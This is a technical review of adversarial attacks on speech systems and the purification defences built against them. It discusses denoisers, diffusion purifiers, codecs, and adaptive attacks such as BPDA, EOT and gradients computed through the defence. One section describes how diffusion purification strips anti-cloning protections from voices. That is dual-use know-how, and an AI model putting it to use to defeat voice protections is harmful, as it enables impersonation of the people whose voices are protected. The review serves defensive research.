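The discriminator follows the design used for speech synthesis in *Parallel WaveGAN* (Yamamoto, Song and Kim, 2019). It has ten convolutional layers and outputs a score at every sample, and the average of these is the recording's score. If AdvEst spaces the layers' inputs as *Parallel WaveGAN* does, each sample's score depends on only 77 samples, or about 5 milliseconds of audio. Scores based on such short spans can reflect the fine texture of the sound, where a noise-like perturbation would show up, but not whether the words or the voice are right.

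### The losses

In most GANs, the discriminator classifies each recording as real or generated. AdvEst uses the dual contrastive loss instead, in which one recording competes with a whole batch of the opposite kind:

$$L_{adv} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log\Big(1+\sum_{x'} e^{D(G(x'))-D(x)}\Big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\log\Big(1+\sum_{x} e^{D(G(x'))-D(x)}\Big)\Big]$$

The first term compares one clean recording with many denoised ones, and the second compares one denoised recording with many clean ones. The discriminator is trained to maximise $L_{adv}$ and the generator is trained to minimise it.

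Suppose a clean recording scores 2 and three denoised ones score 0, 0 and 1. The sum is about 0.64 and the first term is $-\log 1.64 \approx -0.49$. If the generator improves the third recording's score to 3, the term falls to about $-1.38$. That recording now accounts for 68% of the total inside the logarithm and each of the other two for about 3%, so the discriminator's next update in this comparison concentrates on the denoised recording it scored as most like clean audio.

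The evidence for this loss comes from image generation. In *Dual Contrastive Loss and Attention for GANs*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained an image generator with it, changing nothing else. It beat four other GAN losses on four of five image datasets and came second on the fifth. Joshi and colleagues don't compare it with other GAN losses on speech.

The full objective adds the multi-resolution STFT loss as a supervised term:

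$$L = L_{adv} + 0.001\,L_{sup}$$

The supervised term is the only one that compares a denoised recording with its own clean original. In the formula for $L_{adv}$, the discriminator receives one recording at a time, without the adversarial input, so a generator could in principle score well by producing clean speech that differs from what the person said. The supervised term's weight of 0.001 therefore seems very low. Yamamoto and colleagues gave their spectrogram loss a quarter of the weight of their GAN loss, which is 250 times as much, though they used a different GAN loss that may not be on the same scale.

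The supervised term also ignores phase, so only the discriminator can train AdvEst's generator to get the phase right. This might be another reason why the GAN did better than regression on the STFT loss, but it can't explain an advantage over $L_1$ or $L_2$ regression, because both compare waveforms directly. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition*, Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), from the same group, trained a similar denoiser to protect a speech recogniser without a GAN, using only the STFT loss.

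### 190,000 successful attacks

Joshi and colleagues used recordings of celebrities from VoxCeleb2 to attack one speaker identification network, which picks the speaker from a fixed list. They ran FGSM, its iterated version, and PGD and Carlini-Wagner under three norms each. They kept only the attacks that changed a correct answer to a wrong one, which left about 190,000 recordings for training and 10,500 for testing.

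They drew the attack settings at random from wide ranges, following Villalba and colleagues, whose $L_\infty$ limits ran from 0.000003 to 0.03 and whose PGD attacks took 10 to 100 steps. They therefore trained the denoiser on perturbations of very different strengths, whereas Chen and colleagues trained each of their networks on one attack.

Joshi and colleagues also removed silence from the denoiser's training recordings, so the network trains on perturbations that overlap speech, which are harder to estimate. The denoiser may therefore work less well during pauses in real recordings, but they don't compare training with and without silence.

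### Recognising known and unseen attacks

The signature network was trained on adversarial speech, true perturbations and estimated perturbations. The tests on unseen attacks measured how well the system could tell that an attack was new. For these tests, Carlini-Wagner attacks were left out of the training data, including the denoiser's.

| Signature network trained on | Tested on | Accuracy on known attacks (%) | EER for unseen attacks (%) | Same, with clean speech included (%) |
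|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial speech | Adversarial speech | 92.23 | 21.36 | 42.86 |
| True perturbations | True perturbations | 96.26 | 17.04 | 39.43 |
| Estimates | Estimates | 90.79 | 20.75 | 41.45 |
| True perturbations | Estimates | 96.30 | 9.06 | 37.99 |

Using true perturbations halved the classification errors, which supports the argument that speech interferes with classification. In the conference version, Joshi and colleagues softened "prove" to "empirically validate" when describing this result. A network trained on true perturbations did just as well on estimated ones, since the difference between 96.26% and 96.30% is only about four recordings.

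The 90.79% scored by the network trained on estimated perturbations is harder to explain. Networks usually do best on the kind of input they trained on, but the network trained on true perturbations scored higher on the estimates, at 96.30%. The estimates must therefore contain nearly everything that network needed, though Joshi and colleagues take the 90.79% as a sign that they are worse than the true perturbations. Perhaps a network learns the features of each attack more easily from exact examples and can then find them in inexact ones, but chance is hard to rule out without repeated training runs.

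On unseen attacks, the estimates gave an EER of 9.06%, much better than the 17.04% for true perturbations. A perfect denoiser would output the true perturbations, so this improvement must come from the denoiser's mistakes. Joshi and colleagues speculate that the denoiser handles unfamiliar attacks badly, and that its odd output makes them easier to detect. Another of their results fits this explanation: estimates did slightly worse than true perturbations at deciding whether two recordings contained the same unseen attack (an EER of 29.01% compared with 26.17%). Bad estimates would make new attacks look different from familiar ones, but also make them harder to tell apart from each other.

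If the speculation is right, the most impressive figure in *AdvEst* is evidence that a denoiser trained on FGSM and PGD estimates Carlini-Wagner perturbations poorly. That would help with detecting new attacks but make the denoiser worse at removing them.

The 9.06% EER also applies only when another system has already established that the recording was attacked. With clean speech included, the EER was 37.99%, not far from the 50% that guessing would give. Carlini-Wagner perturbations tend to be very small, so a classifier can easily mistake attacked speech for clean speech. In Villalba and colleagues' experiments, about 20% of the attacks at 60 dB were classified as clean speech, compared with 0.5% of those at 30 dB.

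### Recognising an attack and undoing it

None of these figures measures whether the denoised speech is safe to use. Suppose a denoiser always recovers 30% of the perturbation, so that $\hat{\delta} = 0.3\,\delta$. The estimate has the right shape, so a classifier that ignores volume could identify the attack perfectly. But the denoised speech is $x + 0.7\,\delta$, in which the perturbation is only 3 dB weaker, and the victim model may well make the same mistake.

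Joshi and colleagues don't report the SI-SNR of the denoised speech or the speaker identification network's accuracy on it. They also didn't run the classification test with a denoiser trained on noise, so their experiments don't show how much worse such a model would have done.

### The 2024 follow-up

Since clean speech was the weak point, the group next trained a detector only to separate attacked recordings from clean ones. In *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024) reused the AdvEst denoiser and trained the detector on its estimates from 190,000 attacked and 108,000 clean recordings. The detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 6.34% and an AUC, the chance that an attacked recording got a higher rating than a clean one, of 0.982.

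This is far better than the 37.99% in *AdvEst*, but the tasks differ, because the detector had trained on all eight kinds of attack in the test. The detector would also be hard to use for screening recordings, because if one in 1,000 is an attack, an error rate of 6.34% means about 63 false alarms for each attack.

On a second dataset, which covered four kinds of attack on four victim models, the AUC was 0.961. The group then left each attack out of the detector's training in turn. When the test set contained only clean speech and the missing attack, the AUC was 0.983 for FGSM, 0.980 and 0.956 for two versions of PGD, and 0.916 for Carlini-Wagner. The abstract reports a drop in AUC of no more than 0.03 on unknown attacks, which holds for the whole test set but not for Carlini-Wagner alone. These results may overstate performance on unknown attacks, because the denoiser came already trained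 from *AdvEst*, where one version had been trained on every attack, and the paper doesn't specify which version was used.

The size of the denoiser's contribution is unknown because the researchers didn't train a detector on the adversarial speech itself. The abstract's other main figure, 86.48% accuracy in identifying the attack, comes from an experiment in which they deliberately left out the denoiser.

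Adversarial perturbations carry traces of the model they were made to attack, and attacks on similar models leave similar traces. In a further experiment, a classifier picked the right victim model out of four in 72.28% of cases, where guessing would give 25%. It recognised attacks on ECAPA-TDNN 92% of the time but often confused the other three victims, which are all variants of one architecture. A denoiser trained on attacks against one victim could plausibly transfer to similar models and do worse on a different architecture, though these experiments didn't test denoising.

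### The self-attention U-Net

Two years before *AdvEst*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020) compared training a denoiser on noise with training it on adversarial attacks, and did publish the figures, in *Characterizing Speech Adversarial Examples Using Self-Attention U-Net Enhancement*. Their denoiser is a waveform U-Net with an encoder, a decoder and skip connections like those of Demucs. They added attention gates to the decoder. At each moment, a gate compares the current features with earlier ones and blends in those that seem relevant, so the network can draw on distant parts of the recording. They compared this model with an ordinary waveform U-Net and a plain regression network.

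The researchers first trained all three networks on 30 hours of LibriSpeech speech mixed with everyday noise at 0 to 15 dB. On ordinary noisy speech, the self-attention U-Net raised the PESQ speech-quality score from 1.97 to 2.88. They then tested the networks on attacks designed to be played through a loudspeaker and make the speech recogniser DeepSpeech output "open the door", and retrained them with adversarial examples added to the training data.

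| Training data | Denoiser | PESQ | STOI | SNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 1.31 | 0.84 | -1.52 |
| Noise | Regression network | 1.21 | 0.81 | 7.23 |
| Noise | Waveform U-Net | 1.16 | 0.80 | 7.43 |
| Noise | Self-attention U-Net | 1.18 | 0.81 | 7.68 |
| Noise and attacks | Regression network | 2.55 | 0.86 | 7.45 |
| Noise and attacks | Waveform U-Net | 2.72 | 0.88 | 7.67 |
| Noise and attacks | Self-attention U-Net | 2.78 | 0.90 | 7.92 |

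All three networks slightly lowered the PESQ and STOI scores of adversarial speech when trained on noise, but raised them when trained on attacks. Training on attacks instead of noise raised PESQ by 1.3 to 1.6 points, while the best and worst attack-trained architectures differed by only 0.23. Adding attention raised PESQ by 0.06. The training data therefore mattered far more than the architecture, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' later comparison on a different victim model and much quieter attacks.

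The SNR results are puzzling because training on noise alone raised SNR by about 9 dB, and adding attacks to the training hardly changed it. The two versions of the self-attention U-Net left nearly the same amount of error, yet one output scored 1.18 on PESQ and the other 2.78. The starting SNR of -1.52 dB would make the perturbation louder than the speech, and it conflicts with the 10.12 dB that Yang and colleagues state for their attacks elsewhere. They may have compared recordings with room echo to dry originals, which would lower SNR a great deal. The abstract also gives a starting PESQ of 1.13 and a final STOI of 0.96, while the table has 1.31 and 0.90.

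The description of the attack training is ambiguous too. The text describes adding adversarial examples to the training set, but the formula applies an FGSM step to the denoiser's own loss, which produces perturbations that are hard for the denoiser and not necessarily for DeepSpeech. If the training used both, the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

The effect on the recogniser was smaller than one would expect from the quality scores. The self-attention U-Net lowered DeepSpeech's WER from 85.90% to 66.12% on gradient-based attacks. Adversarial training, apparently of the recogniser, lowered it to 19.37% without a denoiser, and adding the U-Net lowered it further to 17.15%. Adversarial training therefore accounted for nearly all of the combined reduction, although a denoiser trained on attacks is supposed to make retraining the recogniser unnecessary.

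### Predicting the perturbation directly

AdvEst estimates the speech and subtracts it from the input to get the perturbation, whereas the waveform remover that Guo and colleagues trained together with its attack estimates the perturbation and subtracts it to get the speech. Both approaches give the same $L_1$ or $L_2$ loss on the waveform, because the two estimates have the same error, but the choice affects how hard the task is for the network. Guo and colleagues' remover can't change any sample by more than 0.05, so it cannot do much damage to the speech, while AdvEst's Conv-TasNet has to rebuild the entire waveform through its filters and decoder.

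Their loss also magnifies faint perturbations, because it compares the remover's noise and mask signals with the generator's. These signals are much larger than the change they make to the waveform. This method requires an attack generator that produces such signals, so it can't be used against PGD.

Newer work on purification mostly uses other designs. *De-AntiFake* uses a diffusion model, which removes noise in many small steps, followed by a second stage guided by the sounds of the words. It adds the second stage because earlier diffusion purifiers moved the embeddings of different speakers closer together when applied to protected voices. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) points out that diffusion is slow, and trains a network to add helpful noise instead of removing harmful noise. Conv-TasNet needs only a single pass, so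 speed was not a reason to stop using it.

### Which design choices an experiment has isolated

| Design choice | Direct comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the training pairs | Yang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues | Large gain in both |
| Attention gates in a waveform U-Net | Yang and colleagues | PESQ 2.72 to 2.78 |
| GAN instead of regression | Joshi and colleagues | GAN better, no figures |
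| Dual contrastive loss instead of other GAN losses | Yu and colleagues | Better on most image collections, not tested on speech |
| Shorter waveform filters | Luo and Mesgarani | 0.8 dB gain in separating voices, not tested on attacks |
| Waveforms instead of spectrograms | None on attacks with the rest held equal | Unknown |
| Removing silence from training data | None | Unknown |

Joshi and colleagues adopted most of these choices together, so the success of their estimates can't be credited to any one of them. Someone building a denoiser has good reason to train on attacks but much weaker reasons to copy the rest of AdvEst. To test whether the GAN helps enough to justify using it, one could train AdvEst's Conv-TasNet on the same 190,000 attacks with plain $L_1$ regression, then compare SI-SNR and the victim model's accuracy for the two versions.

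## Adding random noise before denoising

Training on attacks helped in both direct comparisons (Yang et al. and Chen et al.), but the defender has to collect attacks first and hope that future ones resemble them. Diffusion purification avoids this by adding Gaussian noise much louder than the perturbation, then running a denoiser trained to remove Gaussian noise. The perturbation becomes a minor part of the noisy signal, so the input resembles what the denoiser was trained on.

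### AudioPure

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, adapted this method from images to audio and called their version AudioPure. Its denoiser comes from *DiffWave* (2020), a diffusion model that generates audio. In training, a program adds noise to clean recordings in many small steps, and the network learns to estimate the noise so that it can reverse the steps. After $t$ steps, an adversarial recording $x'$ becomes

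$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \bar{\alpha}_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-\beta_i)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 and $\beta_i$ sets how much noise step $i$ adds. For the first step, $\beta_1$ is 0.0001. The recording shrinks by a negligible factor of 0.99995, and the added noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.0001} = 0.01$. Wu and colleagues' standard attack could change each sample by at most 0.002, so the noise is typically five times as large as the largest possible change.

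DiffWave's schedule has 200 noise-adding steps, and running all of them would replace most of the recording with noise. AudioPure normally runs only three, then uses three denoising steps to recover clean audio. Wu and colleagues prove that each additional noise step makes the distributions of clean and adversarial recordings more alike, which is why a denoiser trained only on clean speech plus Gaussian noise can handle both. But the noise also hides details of the speech, so the number of steps is a compromise.

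Their experiments show this compromise clearly. The task was to recognise spoken digits, and the attacker ran ten steps of PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation of the added noise in brackets:

| Attack limit per sample | 1 step (0.010) | 2 steps (0.017) | 3 steps (0.024) | 5 steps (0.039) | 10 steps (0.074) |
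|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 94 | 90 | 89 | 84 | 67 |
| 0.004 | 76 | 89 | 86 | 83 | 66 |
| 0.008 | 27 | 70 | 85 | 84 | 68 |
| 0.016 | 0 | 21 | 53 | 69 | 63 |

Accuracy was 69% to 76% in the three cases where the noise was 2 to 2.5 times the attack limit. One step worked best against the faintest attack but did not help against the loudest.

With three diffusion steps, AudioPure kept 84% accuracy after 100 steps of PGD at the 0.002 limit, compared with 71% for an adversarially trained classifier. Wu and colleagues also trained a Conv-TasNet denoiser on attacks. Its accuracy fell to 1% when they ran 70 steps of PGD through it, and further training on attacks against the whole system raised this only to 41%. AudioPure scored 84% in the same test. Fine-tuning DiffWave on perturbed speech didn't help, though those perturbations were computed to maximise changes in the spectrogram, without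 using the classifier.

A second version of AudioPure denoised spectrograms instead of waveforms. Against a 100-step PGD attack with an $L_2$ limit on the perturbation, its accuracy was 49%, compared with 84% for the waveform version. This is some evidence for denoising waveforms, but the spectrogram version also used a different network, designed for images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the representation.

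### DAP

*Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification* (Bai, Zhang and Li, 2023) presents DAP, a diffusion purifier trained on speech perturbed with PGD. The paper describes DAP as adding noise before denoising, as AudioPure does. But *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, a 2026 paper with the same first author, Yibo Bai, describes DAP as denoising the adversarial speech without adding noise first. If the later description is right, DAP lacks the step that masks the perturbation.

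The original results already showed that plain noise works well. Under PGD, the verifier's EER was 91.68% without a defence, 3.73% with added noise (standard deviation 0.01) and 3.34% with DAP after 1,000 training iterations. DAP's clearest advantage was in sound quality. If the published quality scores belong to a version trained for longer, that version scored 3.12 on wideband PESQ, compared with 1.56 for added noise.

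Training DAP for longer, to 80,000 iterations, lowered its EER on clean speech from 2.51% to 1.25% but raised its EER under PGD from 3.34% to 7.09%. The training objective may explain this. A diffusion model learns to recover whatever recording the noise was added to, so if Bai and colleagues added noise to adversarial recordings, the network would gradually have learned to restore the perturbation along with the speech. This is only a guess, because they don't specify how they paired clean and adversarial recordings.

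### How much the denoiser contributes

The 2026 study retested these methods on ECAPA-TDNN, with 4,000 verification trials from VoxCeleb and a 50-step MI-FGSM attack. The table also includes PnP, the study's own method, which adds partly learned noise. The adaptive attack runs the same algorithm through the defence and verifier together. SI-SDR is another name for SI-SNR.

| Defence | EER, clean (%) | EER, attacked (%) | EER, adaptive attack (%) | SI-SDR (dB) | Wideband PESQ |
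|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 69.35 | – | 34.70 | 3.78 |
| DAP | 1.65 | 28.15 | – | – | – |
| Gaussian noise, 0.01 | 2.95 | 3.80 | 41.60 | 12.42 | 1.44 |
| AudioPure, 1 step | 2.90 | 3.85 | 10.40 | 12.49 | 1.44 |
| PnP-Gaussian | 4.30 | 6.70 | 53.30 | -9.45 | 1.06 |
| PnP-Diff, 1 step | 1.75 | 4.45 | 11.15 | 13.09 | 1.61 |
| PnP-Diff, 2 steps | 2.40 | 4.10 | 9.35 | 3.67 | 1.17 |
| PnP-Diff with its own denoiser | 2.35 | 5.45 | 20.60 | 21.14 | 3.59 |

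The researchers removed AudioPure's denoiser and kept only the added noise to test which of the two provides the protection. With noise alone, the EER under attack was 4.05%, compared with 3.85% for the full method. Half of the 4,000 trials are matching pairs, so this difference corresponds to about four more wrong rejections. With three steps, noise alone had a lower EER than the full method, at 5.95% compared with 7.00%. The researchers conclude that most of the protection comes from the noise. Adding noise alone also took about a tenth of the time on the same graphics card.

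However, the denoiser in this test barely worked. AudioPure's output had an SI-SDR of 12.49 dB, compared with 12.42 dB for speech with added noise and no denoising, so the denoiser removed less than 2% of the error energy. Adding noise alone and adding noise before denoising were therefore bound to give similar EERs in the ablation.

The likely reason is the denoiser's training data. The researchers used AudioPure's official checkpoint, the DiffWave model trained on spoken digits from zero to nine. That suited Wu and colleagues' digit classifier, but VoxCeleb consists of celebrities talking at length in YouTube videos. The denoiser did help on digits. In a test with very loud noise, where the classifier's answer was a majority vote over noisy copies, denoising raised accuracy from 30% to 45%.

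The study attributes the checkpoint's poor results on PnP's output to training on Gaussian noise rather than learned noise. This can't be the main reason, because the checkpoint did about as badly on speech with ordinary Gaussian noise, improving its SI-SDR by 0.07 dB, compared with 0.06 dB for PnP-Diff.

Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, used the same DiffWave checkpoint on full sentences, also with poor results. They ran targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks on the recogniser DeepSpeech with 900 recordings. The attacks succeeded 71% to 94% of the time, depending on sentence length, and two steps of AudioPure reduced this to zero. But for the longest sentences, the recogniser's character accuracy on attacked speech rose only from 25% to 40%, which is too low for a usable transcript, and its accuracy on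 clean speech fell from 86% to 65%.

The ablation shows that noise alone can protect this speaker verifier from an attack that ignores the defence, but not what a working denoiser would add. The last row of the table is better evidence of a denoiser's effect, because the denoiser there removed most of the noise. Denoising raised the EER under attack from 4.45% to 5.45%, which supports the view that the protection comes from the noise and that denoising undoes a little of it.

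### Why noise alone can work

Chen and colleagues had already found that Gaussian noise protected a verifier better than their attack-trained denoisers, though it left a worse waveform. This is surprising because added noise leaves the whole perturbation in the recording. It would hardly help a linear victim. In the earlier example with 16,000 samples, the aligned perturbation moves the score by 16, while noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically moves it by about 1.3 in a random direction, so the attack would still succeed.

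Real verifiers aren't linear. ECAPA-TDNN in this study takes the logarithm of the energy in 80 frequency bands as its input. Suppose a quiet band contains 1 unit of energy from the original recording and 10 from the perturbation. Without added noise, the perturbation raises the band's level by 10.4 dB. The SI-SDR figures imply that the added noise had about 170 times the perturbation's energy, which would be 1,700 units in this band. With that noise, the perturbation raises the level by only about 0.03 dB on average.

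This masking doesn't help in bands where the speech is much louder than the noise. There, the defence probably works because the attacker tuned the perturbation to one exact recording. Adding noise changes the verifier's input and therefore its gradients, so the perturbation no longer aligns with them as well.

### Learning which noise to add

PnP stands for positive-incentive noise predictor, meaning a network that predicts noise which helps the victim model. A waveform U-Net looks at the recording and proposes a noise signal. The method scales this signal to an $L_2$ norm of 1, which gives $u$, and mixes it with ordinary Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:

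$$n = \lambda u + \sqrt{1-\lambda^2}\,\varepsilon$$

With $\lambda = 0.7$, about half of the noise energy comes from the learned part if both parts are scaled to the same power. PnP-Diff replaces $\varepsilon$ in the diffusion formula with this mixture. PnP-Gaussian adds the mixture to the recording without the formula's scaling, which leaves the speech barely recognisable and gives PnP-Gaussian the worst result on every measure in the table.

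The training loss uses the verifier, whose weights stay fixed. With $s$ for the similarity between two embeddings, $x$ for the clean recording, and $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{x}'$ for the processed clean and adversarial versions, the main part is

$$L = \max\big(0,\, m - s(x,\hat{x})\big) + \max\big(0,\, m - s(x,\hat{x}')\big)$$

With $m = 0.9$, a similarity of 0.7 adds 0.2 to the loss, and anything above 0.9 adds nothing. A second term penalises loud noise. This loss is the speech counterpart of Liao and colleagues' feature-guided loss for images.

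Learned noise mainly helps on clean speech. One step of PnP-Diff gave a clean EER of 1.75%, compared with 2.95% for Gaussian noise of about the same size, but a slightly higher EER under attack. Gaussian noise at half the amplitude may be a fairer comparison. It gave 2.20% on clean speech and 4.75% under attack. PnP-Diff had a lower EER in both cases, by less than half a percentage point.

Two-step PnP-Diff gives stronger evidence that the network has learned to add a lot of noise without hiding the speaker's identity. Its schedule rises more steeply than AudioPure's, so two steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.035. Its equal error rate (EER) on clean audio was 2.40%, compared with 4.35% for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Two-step PnP-Diff also cut the success rate of FAKEBOB, the black-box attack, from 76.6% to 2.4%, though the same Gaussian noise cut it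 to 2.5%.

PnP-Diff was trained only on attacks against ECAPA-TDNN, but it also protected three other speaker verifiers, reducing their equal error rate (EER) under attack from 57–70% to 0.7–2.9%. The study doesn't report how well adding noise alone protects those verifiers, so the trained part of PnP-Diff may have contributed little to this result.

The drawback is poor audio quality. PnP-Diff reduced wideband PESQ from 3.78 to 1.61 with one step and to 1.17 with two, and Whisper's WER on attacked speech rose from 4.69% to 6.15% and 9.61%. For recordings that people will listen to, the researchers trained a separate DiffWave denoiser on speech with PnP's own noise. Unlike the digit checkpoint, this model was trained on the right kind of speech and noise, and it restored PESQ to 3.59 and SI-SDR to 21.14 dB. That SI-SDR is still far below the adversarial speech's 34.70 dB, so the final waveform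 was further from the original than the attacked one.

### Attacking a random defence

An attacker who knows about the added noise can look for a perturbation that works despite it. The usual method, expectation over transformation (EOT), runs the defence several times at each step with different random noise and averages the gradients. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor* describes adaptive attacks that compute gradients through the whole defended system, but it describes no averaging over noise draws. The momentum in MI-FGSM provides some averaging, because it adds up gradients from all 50 steps.

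Even so, the attack raised the EER to 41.60% when Gaussian noise was the only defense, compared with 10.40% against AudioPure and 9.35% against two-step PnP-Diff, the best learned version.

AudioPure's figure is hard to believe. Its denoiser changed the noisy speech so little that the verifier received almost the same input as with noise alone, yet the attack did far less damage. The most likely explanation is that gradients computed through the denoiser's many layers were a poor guide for the attack. An attacker who left the denoiser out when computing gradients, treating the defence as plain noise, might get close to 41.60%, but the study didn't test this. PnP-Diff's results might be too optimistic for the same reason. Its two-step version also adds about 3.5 times as much noise as AudioPure, which could explain its slightly lower EER.

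The test of adaptive examples for Gaussian noise may have used the same noise to compute the attack and to score it. When the researchers removed the noise, the EER dropped from 41.60% to 2.40%. A perturbation that survives many different noise draws would normally work without noise too, so these perturbations may have fit only a single draw.

Wu and colleagues ran EOT against AudioPure on spoken digits and found that averaging over more draws hardly changed AudioPure's accuracy. They didn't include noise without denoising in that test, so it is unclear whether the denoiser made AudioPure robust or only made the gradients less useful.

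### Neural codecs

A neural audio codec removes detail instead of covering it with noise. An encoder network turns the recording into a series of vectors, and the codec replaces each one with the closest entry in a codebook. A second codebook approximates the remaining error, and each further codebook approximates the error left by the one before. For example, if a value is 7.3 and the nearest entry in the first codebook is 5, the second codebook might round the remaining 2.3 to 2. Using fewer codebooks makes the sound coarser and leaves less capacity to encode a faint perturbation.

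*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tested three neural codecs in front of speech recognisers. PGD with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.001 raised Whisper's WER from 5.25% to 38.46%. The codecs reduced it to between 8.94% and 11.07%, about half the WER obtained with the older formats MP3 and Opus. A medium number of codebooks often worked best, since too few damaged the speech and too many reproduced the perturbation.

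These attacks did not account for the codec. Codebooks are hard to attack adaptively because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the chosen entry the same, so the gradient is zero. A common workaround, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the real codec but computes gradients as if it had returned its input unchanged. The codecs looked very robust to BPDA with EOT at a limit of 0.005. Whisper's WER was only about 7% with each codec, whereas PGD raised it to 76.78% with no defence.

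Prescott and colleagues then measured how much each attack had raised the loss it was meant to maximise, and found that BPDA had raised it only a little. Their own attack, SoftVQ-PGD, replaces each choice of codebook entry with a weighted average that favours the nearest entries, which gives useful gradients. They used this average only to compute the perturbation, which they then tested on the unmodified codec. WER rose substantially at low and medium numbers of codebooks, and the apparent best setting largely disappeared. The BPDA result was therefore mostly due to a weak attack, and a defender who relied on the earlier tests would have chosen a poor number of codebooks.

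Codecs also protected speaker verification less well than Gaussian noise did. In the 2026 study of PnP, the equal error rate (EER) under a 50-step MI-FGSM attack ranged from 8.65% to 18.85% with three codecs, compared with 3.80% with Gaussian noise.

### Purifying protected voices

*De-AntiFake* takes the side of a voice cloner who wants to remove a protective perturbation. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned DiffWave on LibriSpeech, so their purifier had learned from full sentences. They tested it on three protections and up to six cloning systems. The table gives the percentage of clones that one speaker verifier accepted as the real person:

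| Protection | No purification | AudioPure | AudioPure plus refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15.2 | 40.1 | 66.0 |
| AttackVC | 10.8 | 73.4 | 75.0 |
| VoiceGuard | 3.6 | 65.6 | 72.3 |

The refinement stage is a second diffusion model, which works on spectrograms and uses a transcript to look up the typical spectrum of each speech sound. It was trained on pairs of clean recordings and their purified versions, never on protected recordings. This works because purified clean speech and purified protected speech have similar embeddings, so the model's input always resembles its training data. Without the purification stage, the model received protected speech directly, and acceptance across all three protections fell from 71.1% to 35.0%. Removing the transcript reduced acceptance only to 69.5%.

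Ordinary enhancers may do about as well against AntiFake as methods that add noise first. In Kim and colleagues' test, an ECAPA-TDNN verifier accepted about half of the clones that SV2TTS made from recordings cleaned with the enhancer MP-SENet. In *De-AntiFake*, a similar verifier accepted 28% after AudioPure and 65% after refinement. The comparison is rough because the recordings and thresholds differed, but it suggests that adding noise isn't always necessary when the perturbation is loud enough to hear.

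The researchers also let the protector compute perturbations through the purifier. Even with 15 noise draws per step, more than 80% of the resulting clones still passed a second verifier. However, one of their attacks used BPDA, which Prescott and colleagues found, when testing codecs, can make a defence look much stronger than it is. The other attack used proper gradients, but only through the first stage.

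### Purifying only suspicious recordings

Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, protected models that distinguish synthetic speech from real speech. Purification is riskier here because these detectors rely on faint traces that speech synthesis leaves behind, and a denoiser may remove those too. Kayhan and Yan therefore purify a recording strongly only if it looks suspicious:

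1. Purify a copy of the recording lightly and run the detector on both versions.
2. Subtract the copy's score for "real" from the original's. Perturbed deepfakes tend to lose much of their score, because their apparent realness depends on the perturbation.
3. If the drop is unusually large compared with unperturbed recordings, purify the original strongly. Otherwise, leave it alone.

*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor* had used a similar signal in speaker verification. It detected 96.6% of attacked recordings from the change in the verifier's score after purification, with false alarms on 1% of clean recordings.

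The diffusion model here works on spectrogram magnitudes and keeps the original phase. Kayhan and Yan fine-tuned it on both real and synthetic speech, so that it wouldn't treat the traces of synthesis as noise. The table gives EERs in per cent for AASIST, one of three detectors they tested:

| Defence | Clean | PGD, $L_\infty$ | PGD, $L_2$ | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 61.92 | 49.42 | 46.50 |
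| Gaussian noise alone | 9.83 | 18.83 | 20.58 | 41.42 |
| Diffusion purification of everything | 4.11 | 9.17 | 10.42 | 5.75 |
| Purification of suspicious recordings | 1.83 | 4.25 | 5.00 | 2.08 |

Noise alone did much worse than noise followed by denoising, the opposite of the result in speaker verification. One defence adds noise to the waveform and the other to the spectrogram, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of denoising. Still, a denoiser trained on suitable recordings seems to matter when the victim model depends on details that noise would hide. On another detector, Res-TSSDNet, noise alone raised the EER on clean audio from 2.17% to 24.42%.

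Selective purification was less successful on Res-TSSDNet, where the EER under attack stayed between 15.7% and 21.4%. Kayhan and Yan also chose the purification strengths and the threshold using examples of the same three attacks, so the results may be somewhat worse on other attacks. The method is also slow, taking an average of 8 to 15 seconds for an ordinary recording, depending on the detector, and 31 to 52 seconds for an attacked one.

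Kayhan and Yan ran an adaptive attack that used BPDA with eight noise draws per step and included the suspicion test in the system under attack. The attack kept most perturbed recordings just below the threshold, so the system flagged only about a third of them, compared with more than 90% before. AASIST's EER rose to 25.00%, worse than the 16.67% with simple quantisation. The test used only 120 synthetic and 120 real recordings and 20 attack steps, and Kayhan and Yan expect a longer attack might do more damage.

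## Attacks computed through the denoiser, and training against them

Kayhan and Yan's selective purifier protected deepfake detectors well until the attacker computed perturbations through the purifier and detector together. Developers tested most of the denoisers in earlier sections only on perturbations made for the undefended victim model, which can make a defence look much safer than it is.

### The denoiser as extra layers

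A denoiser network consists of the same kinds of layers as the victim model, so an attacker who has both sets of weights can treat them as one longer network. With $D$ for the denoiser and $f$ for the victim, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the incoming audio:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(D(x)), y\big) = J_D(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L\big(f(z), y\big)\Big|_{z = D(x)}$$

The last factor is the gradient that an ordinary attack would use, computed at the denoised audio $z$. The matrix $J_D(x)$ describes how each output sample of the denoiser changes with each input sample, and multiplying by its transpose gives the gradient with respect to the denoiser's input. Standard machine-learning software does this multiplication automatically. PGD is otherwise unchanged but takes longer to run.

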